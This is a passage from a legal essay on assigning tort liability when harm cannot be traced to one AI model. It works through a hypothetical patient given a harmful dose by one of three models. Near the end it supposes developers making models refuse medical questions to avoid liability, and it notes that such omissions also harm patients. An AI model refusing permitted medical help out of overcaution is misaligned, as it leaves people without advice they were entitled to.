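Missing records can make the pharmacy's case look like the hospital's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three reasons why people may fail to identify the agent responsible for an outcome. The record may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many actions that were each reasonable. Better records can solve the first two problems but not the last, which the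 paper calls diffuse causation.

Market-share liability and risk contribution theory both assume that one product caused the damage, so they are a poor fit for the pharmacy case, in which all three agents caused it. An English doctrine described in Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) fits better. If several wrongdoers together caused damage that would not otherwise have happened, a court can hold one of them liable for having "materially contributed" to it. The barristers see no reason why this doctrine should not apply to AI.

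If each company's agent acted reasonably on what it knew, and each company was reasonable to use it, there are no "wrongdoers" for the pharmacy to accuse of negligence. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) looks for a solution in company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without blaming any one employee. But three agents that deal with one another for an afternoon don't have a firm's assets or legal identity, so a legislature would have to decide in advance who is liable for the harm they cause.

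### When the model is known but several parties played a part

Much recent work on AI liability concerns cases like St. Clair's, in which the victim can identify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility is spread among model developers, businesses that build applications, deployers and users. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Hilbert would consider what each party intended and could foresee, and apply joint and several liability when nobody can separate their contributions.

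The Future of Life Institute's bill would generally make any developer, distributor or deployer in this supply chain jointly and severally liable if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. The bill would also void contracts that make deployers reimburse the developer, because its drafters believe developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to businesses with little ability to test the model.

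The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases.

If an AI system cannot bear legal fault, jurors may shift some of its share of the blame to victims or users. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI. About a third assigned some of the blame to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the participants to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed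 the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

In Wisconsin, a defendant with at least 51 percent of the blame can be made to pay the other defendants' shares, so reassigning the AI's share could change how much the victim recovers. Suppose a juror assigns 40 percent of the blame to the deployer and 20 percent each to the user, the victim and the AI. If the AI's share goes to the deployer, the deployer has 60 percent and owes the victim everything except the victim's own 20 percent. If it goes to the user, the deployer owes only 40 percent, and the victim must collect the other 40 percent from the user, who may have no money. Nguyen and colleagues therefore favor joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care.

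Users may also be impossible to find. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that an image generator is defectively designed if it lets people make sexual images of real people and provides no way to trace who made them. The victim could then sue the generator's company. This assumes that she knows which generator was used, although a watermark that led to the user could often identify the generator too.

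In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would apply negligence to some uses of AI and product liability, strict liability or special legislation to others, rather than one rule to all. Courts can often judge whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its output. Under this approach, a legislature could adopt a sharing rule for untraceable cyberattacks without also applying it to chatbots or self-driving cars.

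### When AI's part in the harm is uncertain

The teenager's parents need help proving causation itself, and Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can provide some. Courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who was last seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court made the defendant pay full damages.

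By the same reasoning, a jury might hear the parents' case if the parents had strong evidence that the developer had ignored a known danger to vulnerable users. This route is more promising for them than risk contribution theory because it relaxes the requirement for the proof they lack. Risk contribution theory would excuse them from identifying the company, which they can already name.

A class action may work better when an AI system treats thousands of people in the same way. Suppose a lender's model rejects 1,200 Black applicants and a fair one would have rejected 1,000. Statistics can show that about 200 people were denied loans because of bias, but not which 200. Running the applications through a fair model may not identify them, because two equally fair models can give different results for the same person.

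The law professor David Rosenberg proposed a solution to similar uncertainty in cases about toxic substances. A court would calculate the total harm and divide that amount among everyone who might have suffered it. If each of the 200 lost loans was worth $6,000, the lender would pay $1.2 million and each of the 1,200 applicants would receive $1,000. Most would receive money for a loss they had not suffered, and the real victims would recover only a sixth of theirs. Judges have been reluctant to adopt the method on their own authority, so it would probably need legislation.

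## Applying the Wisconsin rule to AI models, element by element

Dana, an invented patient, takes a blood thinner and asks a health app how to catch up after missing two doses. The app sends each question to an AI model from one of three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, depending on price and traffic. Their models answer 50, 30 and 20 percent of the app's questions, respectively, and the app keeps no record of which one answered. The dose in the answer Dana receives is far too high. She takes it and suffers bleeding in the brain. The app's owner has gone out of business.

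Section 895.046 would probably defeat Dana's claim today, because the three models are not identical products. Her case is still a useful test of the rule as *Collins* and *Thomas* left it. She starts in a better position than Steven Thomas did, because she has a screenshot of the app's answer and her doctors can connect the overdose to the bleeding.

The developers would reply that the model can't be identified because the app's owner didn't record which one produced each answer. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, thought the case for sharing liability was stronger when the nature of the product and the injury makes the maker hard to identify, and weaker when the gap in the evidence is an accident, which counts against Dana. Her best answer is that the developers could have required the app to keep records as a condition of using their models, while she had no say in whether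 it kept them.

### Are the three models interchangeable?

Lior assumes that different companies' AI systems are alike because they are based on similar methods. Dana's three models are plainly alike in the first sense of fungibility, which is having the same function, since the app swaps one for another throughout the day.

The second sense is whether she could tell their answers apart. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71 to 82 percent, depending on the pair of models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request look alike on this measure. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent passed the original study's threshold for convergence. The objection matters little to Dana, who needs to show only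 that she could not tell the source of the text on her screen by reading it.

An expert might be able to tell more about which model wrote an answer than the plaintiff could. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model, against 0.750 between answers from different ones. Models do differ in how they answer, but an average difference of that size is weak evidence of which model wrote one short answer.

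The third sense, equal risk, is the only one Rostron considers essential to market-share liability, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

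However, models that share errors can pose different risks. Suppose Cedar's model gives dangerous doses five times as often as Alder's, but the two name the same dose whenever both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure would show perfect agreement even though one product is much riskier than the other.

Medical studies that count dangerous answers usually find unequal rates:

- *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* asked ChatGPT and Gemini how long patients should stop blood thinners before regional anesthesia. They matched the guidelines about equally often, 64 and 62 percent of the time, but ChatGPT gave a dangerously short interval in 20 percent of its answers and Gemini in 12 percent.
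- *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* found safety concerns in 15 percent of ChatGPT's answers, 20 percent of Claude's, 42.5 percent of Copilot's and 62.5 percent of Gemini's.
- *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which the rate of unsafe answers to 222 patient questions ranged from 5 to 13 percent across four models.

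These rates come from particular model versions answering particular questions, so they are a poor guide to which company's model is safest now. They do show that models with similar accuracy can pose different dangers.

Researchers also disagree about whether models fail on the same medical questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 radiology questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, 18 to 33 models chose a dangerous answer. But *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared each model's 100 worst cases and found that two models typically had only about 39 in common. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models and found few questions that all of them passed or all of them failed.

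Alder, Birch and Cedar's models share no dangerous ingredient like the lead in white lead carbonate, and their risks are probably unequal. That would be a serious obstacle in California, but Wisconsin law is less clear. *Godoy* limited the theory to identically defective products, but the factors in *Collins* allow a jury to assign a larger share of liability to the maker of a more dangerous product.

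### Dividing the damages by risk

Suppose Alder's model gives a dangerous answer to 0.2 percent of dosing questions, Birch's to 0.5 percent and Cedar's to 1 percent. Dana's damages are $900,000. The app's old bills show how many questions each developer handled, so nobody has to reconstruct a national market.

| Developer | Share of questions | Dangerous answers per 100,000 questions to the app | Share of risk | Payment by usage | Payment by risk |
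|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 100 | 22% | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| Birch | 30% | 150 | 33% | $270,000 | $300,000 |
| Cedar | 20% | 200 | 44% | $180,000 | $400,000 |

Alder handles the most questions but is the least likely source of the answer that hurt Dana. Dividing damages by usage would make its share of the damages more than twice its share of the risk.

Rostron proposed this kind of correction for products that are not fungible and called it proportional share liability. A court could start with market shares and adjust them using product tests or expert opinion. It could also ignore market shares and use injuries whose source is known. For example, if other health apps kept records, the court could use the injuries traced to each developer to help divide liability for the untraced ones. Rostron thought Wisconsin's rule came closer to this approach than any other state's.

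In *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a family could not identify the maker of a vaccine that they believed had damaged their daughter's brain. Eli Lilly said that its version was safer than its competitors' and that it could measure the difference. Judge William Dreier of New Jersey's intermediate appeals court told the trial judge to start with market shares and reduce the share of any company that proved its vaccine had a lower rate of injury. The state's supreme court reversed the decision two years later.

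For AI, the difficulty is measuring rates this low. Alder's model would have about a two-in-three chance of giving no dangerous answers on a 200-question test. Over 10,000 questions, it would give 20 on average, but chance could easily produce anything from 12 to 29. The orthodontic study used 40 answers per chatbot, so its estimate of 15 percent for ChatGPT was consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 29 percent.

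The test questions would also have to resemble Dana's. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models from 0 to 4 for the harm done by what they left out. In one scenario about reducing harm, GPT-5.2 scored 4 and no other model scored above 2. In five of the emergency scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0 and Llama 4 scored 2. Dividing liability by a general safety ranking could therefore give the largest share to the wrong company.

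The developers have the most data, but Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from testing their products because the results can become evidence against them. Dividing damages by risk gives at least the safest company a reason to test, as Eli Lilly's position in *Shackil* suggests. Alder could also test Birch's and Cedar's models itself if the versions the app used were still available.

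### How a developer could clear itself

Dana's screenshot shows to the minute when the app answered, so Justice Wilcox's objection in *Thomas* to the long period of exposure has little force here. A developer could clear itself with a version history showing that it had not yet begun serving the app or that its service was down that evening.

Logs could show which model answered Dana's question. If Alder and Birch have complete logs and neither contains the question, Cedar must have answered it. But the developers would be searching their own records, so Dana would need some way to check that nothing was missing.

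A developer can also mark its model's text, for instance with a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words. A one-sentence dosing instruction has little room for such a pattern, and an app that rewrites the answer could destroy it. A missing mark would therefore be weak evidence that the developer's model did not write the text. No court appears to have considered this kind of proof in a case like Dana's.

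A third method, which has no equivalent for DES, is to repeat the question. Experts could ask each model Dana's question 1,000 times. Suppose the harmful dose appears once from Alder's model, 10 times from Birch's and 200 times from Cedar's. Allowing for how often the app used each model, the probability that Cedar's gave the answer is about 92 percent. If the court accepts statistical proof, Dana can sue Cedar in the ordinary way. The method resembles the chemical exculpation in *Burton*. It works only if the developers kept the old versions and someone knows what instructions the app added to each question.

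Repeating the question helps least when all three models often give the same wrong dose. Dana would then most need risk contribution theory, and the companies would have the weakest grounds for objecting that their products are unequal. If Kim and colleagues are right that more accurate models share more errors, such cases could make up a larger share of the remaining injuries as models improve.

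#### Does the rule reward good records?

Market-share liability alone gives developers little reason to keep records, as the example of the 100 cyberattacks showed. Wisconsin's rule can give them more reason, because Butler made companies bear the consequences of missing records. A trial judge may also let the jury consider poor record-keeping when it compares the companies' fault.

That would be harsh on a developer that deletes medical conversations to protect its users' privacy. One compromise is to keep only a short code computed from each answer. The code would be enough to check whether Dana's screenshot matched an answer, but only if the app had displayed the answer unchanged.

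### Models that anyone can download

Suppose instead that Cedar had published its model's weights and the app's owner ran a copy on a rented server. Cedar would have no billing records or usage logs for the app, and might never have heard of it. Download counts would not help much, because one copy can answer a million questions or none. Cedar might also be a small research group with no money.

If the jury divides fault among all three companies by risk, neither Alder nor Birch reaches the 51 percent at which Wisconsin makes a negligent company pay the others' shares. Dana collects $500,000 from them but cannot collect Cedar's $400,000. If the jury considers only Alder and Birch, it assigns them 40 and 60 percent, and Birch owes the full $900,000. Birch therefore has a strong reason to prove Cedar's fault even though Cedar cannot pay.

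Good logs could leave Dana worse off. If Alder and Birch show that they never received her question, she has identified the responsible developer, but she may collect nothing if that developer is insolvent. Risk contribution theory helps plaintiffs who cannot identify the responsible company, and it does not solve the problem of insolvency.

Downloadable models also create the one situation in which AI products are identical. Page (2019), in *Write This Down*, suggested that market-share liability might suit 3D printing, because several manufacturers can sell products made from the same blueprint. Similarly, three hosting companies could run exact copies of Cedar's model for one app. If the hosts used the same settings, the copies would be equally risky, so dividing liability by usage would be fair. But Dana would need the theory only to sue the hosts, because everyone would know that Cedar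 had made the model.

### Proving that each developer was at fault

Dana must still show that the developers sold a defective product or failed to take reasonable care. Product liability is possible, since a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that chatbots can be products. But one wrong answer does not prove that a chatbot is defective.

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer it when a model's behavior clearly violates what people may legitimately expect of it. That would help a patient who knew which model had answered. Dana knows only that one of the three failed badly, but not which one, and that failure is not evidence of how much care was taken with the other two.

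Dana therefore needs a fault that all three developers share. Rostron contrasts two vaccine cases on this point. In 1983 a California appeals court refused to spread liability across the makers of a polio vaccine because the plaintiff claimed that one unknown company had produced a bad batch. In *Morris v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1987), a federal court was willing to consider market-share liability because the plaintiff alleged that all five makers of another vaccine used the same flawed manufacturing and testing methods. Dana's case would resemble *Morris* if all three developers had offered their models for medical use without testing them on doses, and the polio case if only Cedar had skipped the tests.

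Alder may be the hardest defendant to fault. If 0.2 percent is the best rate that anyone can achieve, its model may not be defective, and its rate would be evidence that Birch and Cedar could have done better. Rostron states the usual rule that a plaintiff must prove wrongdoing by every company that might have caused the injury. Under that rule, if Alder did nothing wrong, Birch and Cedar would also escape liability, because the harmful answer might have come from Alder's model.

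*Collins* let a plaintiff sue a single company, so Wisconsin might not follow that rule. But all DES had the same defect, and Callow did not have to decide what happens when one possible source is blameless. A sensible answer would be to let Dana recover 78 percent of her damages, which is Birch's and Cedar's combined share of the risk, and leave Alder's 22 percent uncompensated.

### Is the model pigment and the app paint?

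Under *Burton*, a company is liable for its own pigment but not for paint containing someone else's. A general-purpose model looks like pigment because it is an ingredient that many businesses put into different products, while the health app looks like paint. On this comparison, Dana could use the theory to sue Alder, Birch and Cedar, but not the maker of an unidentified app.

The comparison fails on the source of the danger. Butler reasoned at ¶ 159 that paint makers did not alter the toxicity of the lead and at most diluted it. An app can change a model's behavior far more than that. Wind and colleagues ran the same 34 models in six different setups, and the setup explained 45 percent of the variation in dangerous errors, compared with 8 percent for the model's family. The models made dangerous errors on 12 percent of questions with no reference material and on 2.6 percent with short explanations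 written by clinicians.

The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote those explanations, so we should not expect such a large improvement from a real app. Retrieving articles from a radiology website, which an app could do, reduced the rate only to 9.6 percent. Even so, the developers could fairly argue that Dana's injury came partly from the app's failure to give their models reliable dosing information. That argument supports assigning the app's owner a large share of the fault. It would excuse the developers completely only if their models were reasonably safe for the uses the developers had promoted or should have expected.

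### Would careful developers pay for careless ones?

Under a division by usage they would, and the careless ones would have little reason to improve. Suppose all the dangerous answers in the table cause equal injuries and nobody can trace any of the injuries to a particular model. If Cedar halves its error rate, it prevents 100 of the 450 injuries. But Cedar pays a fifth of every award, so its bill falls by the cost of only 20 injuries. The other 80 percent of the saving goes to its competitors.

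If courts divide the damages by risk, Cedar's bill falls by the cost of all 100 injuries. Risk weighting is therefore the best reply to the objection, if courts can measure the rates. If they cannot, they must choose between dividing the damages roughly and leaving Dana with the whole loss. Rostron would accept a reasonable estimate, particularly if the information is poor because the companies failed to test their products.

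Developers might also respond to liability by making their models refuse medical questions. When New Jersey's supreme court reversed Judge Dreier in *Shackil*, it similarly feared that shared liability would threaten the supply of vaccines. But withholding medical advice can also harm patients. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 models and four clinical tools on medical consultations and found that more than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A rule that punished only bad advice could make models less useful without making patients safer.

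To avoid this, courts would have to treat a harmful refusal as a possible defect too, which would be difficult when a patient can seek advice elsewhere. The New Jersey court could also point to the federal vaccine compensation program, but Dana has nothing similar.
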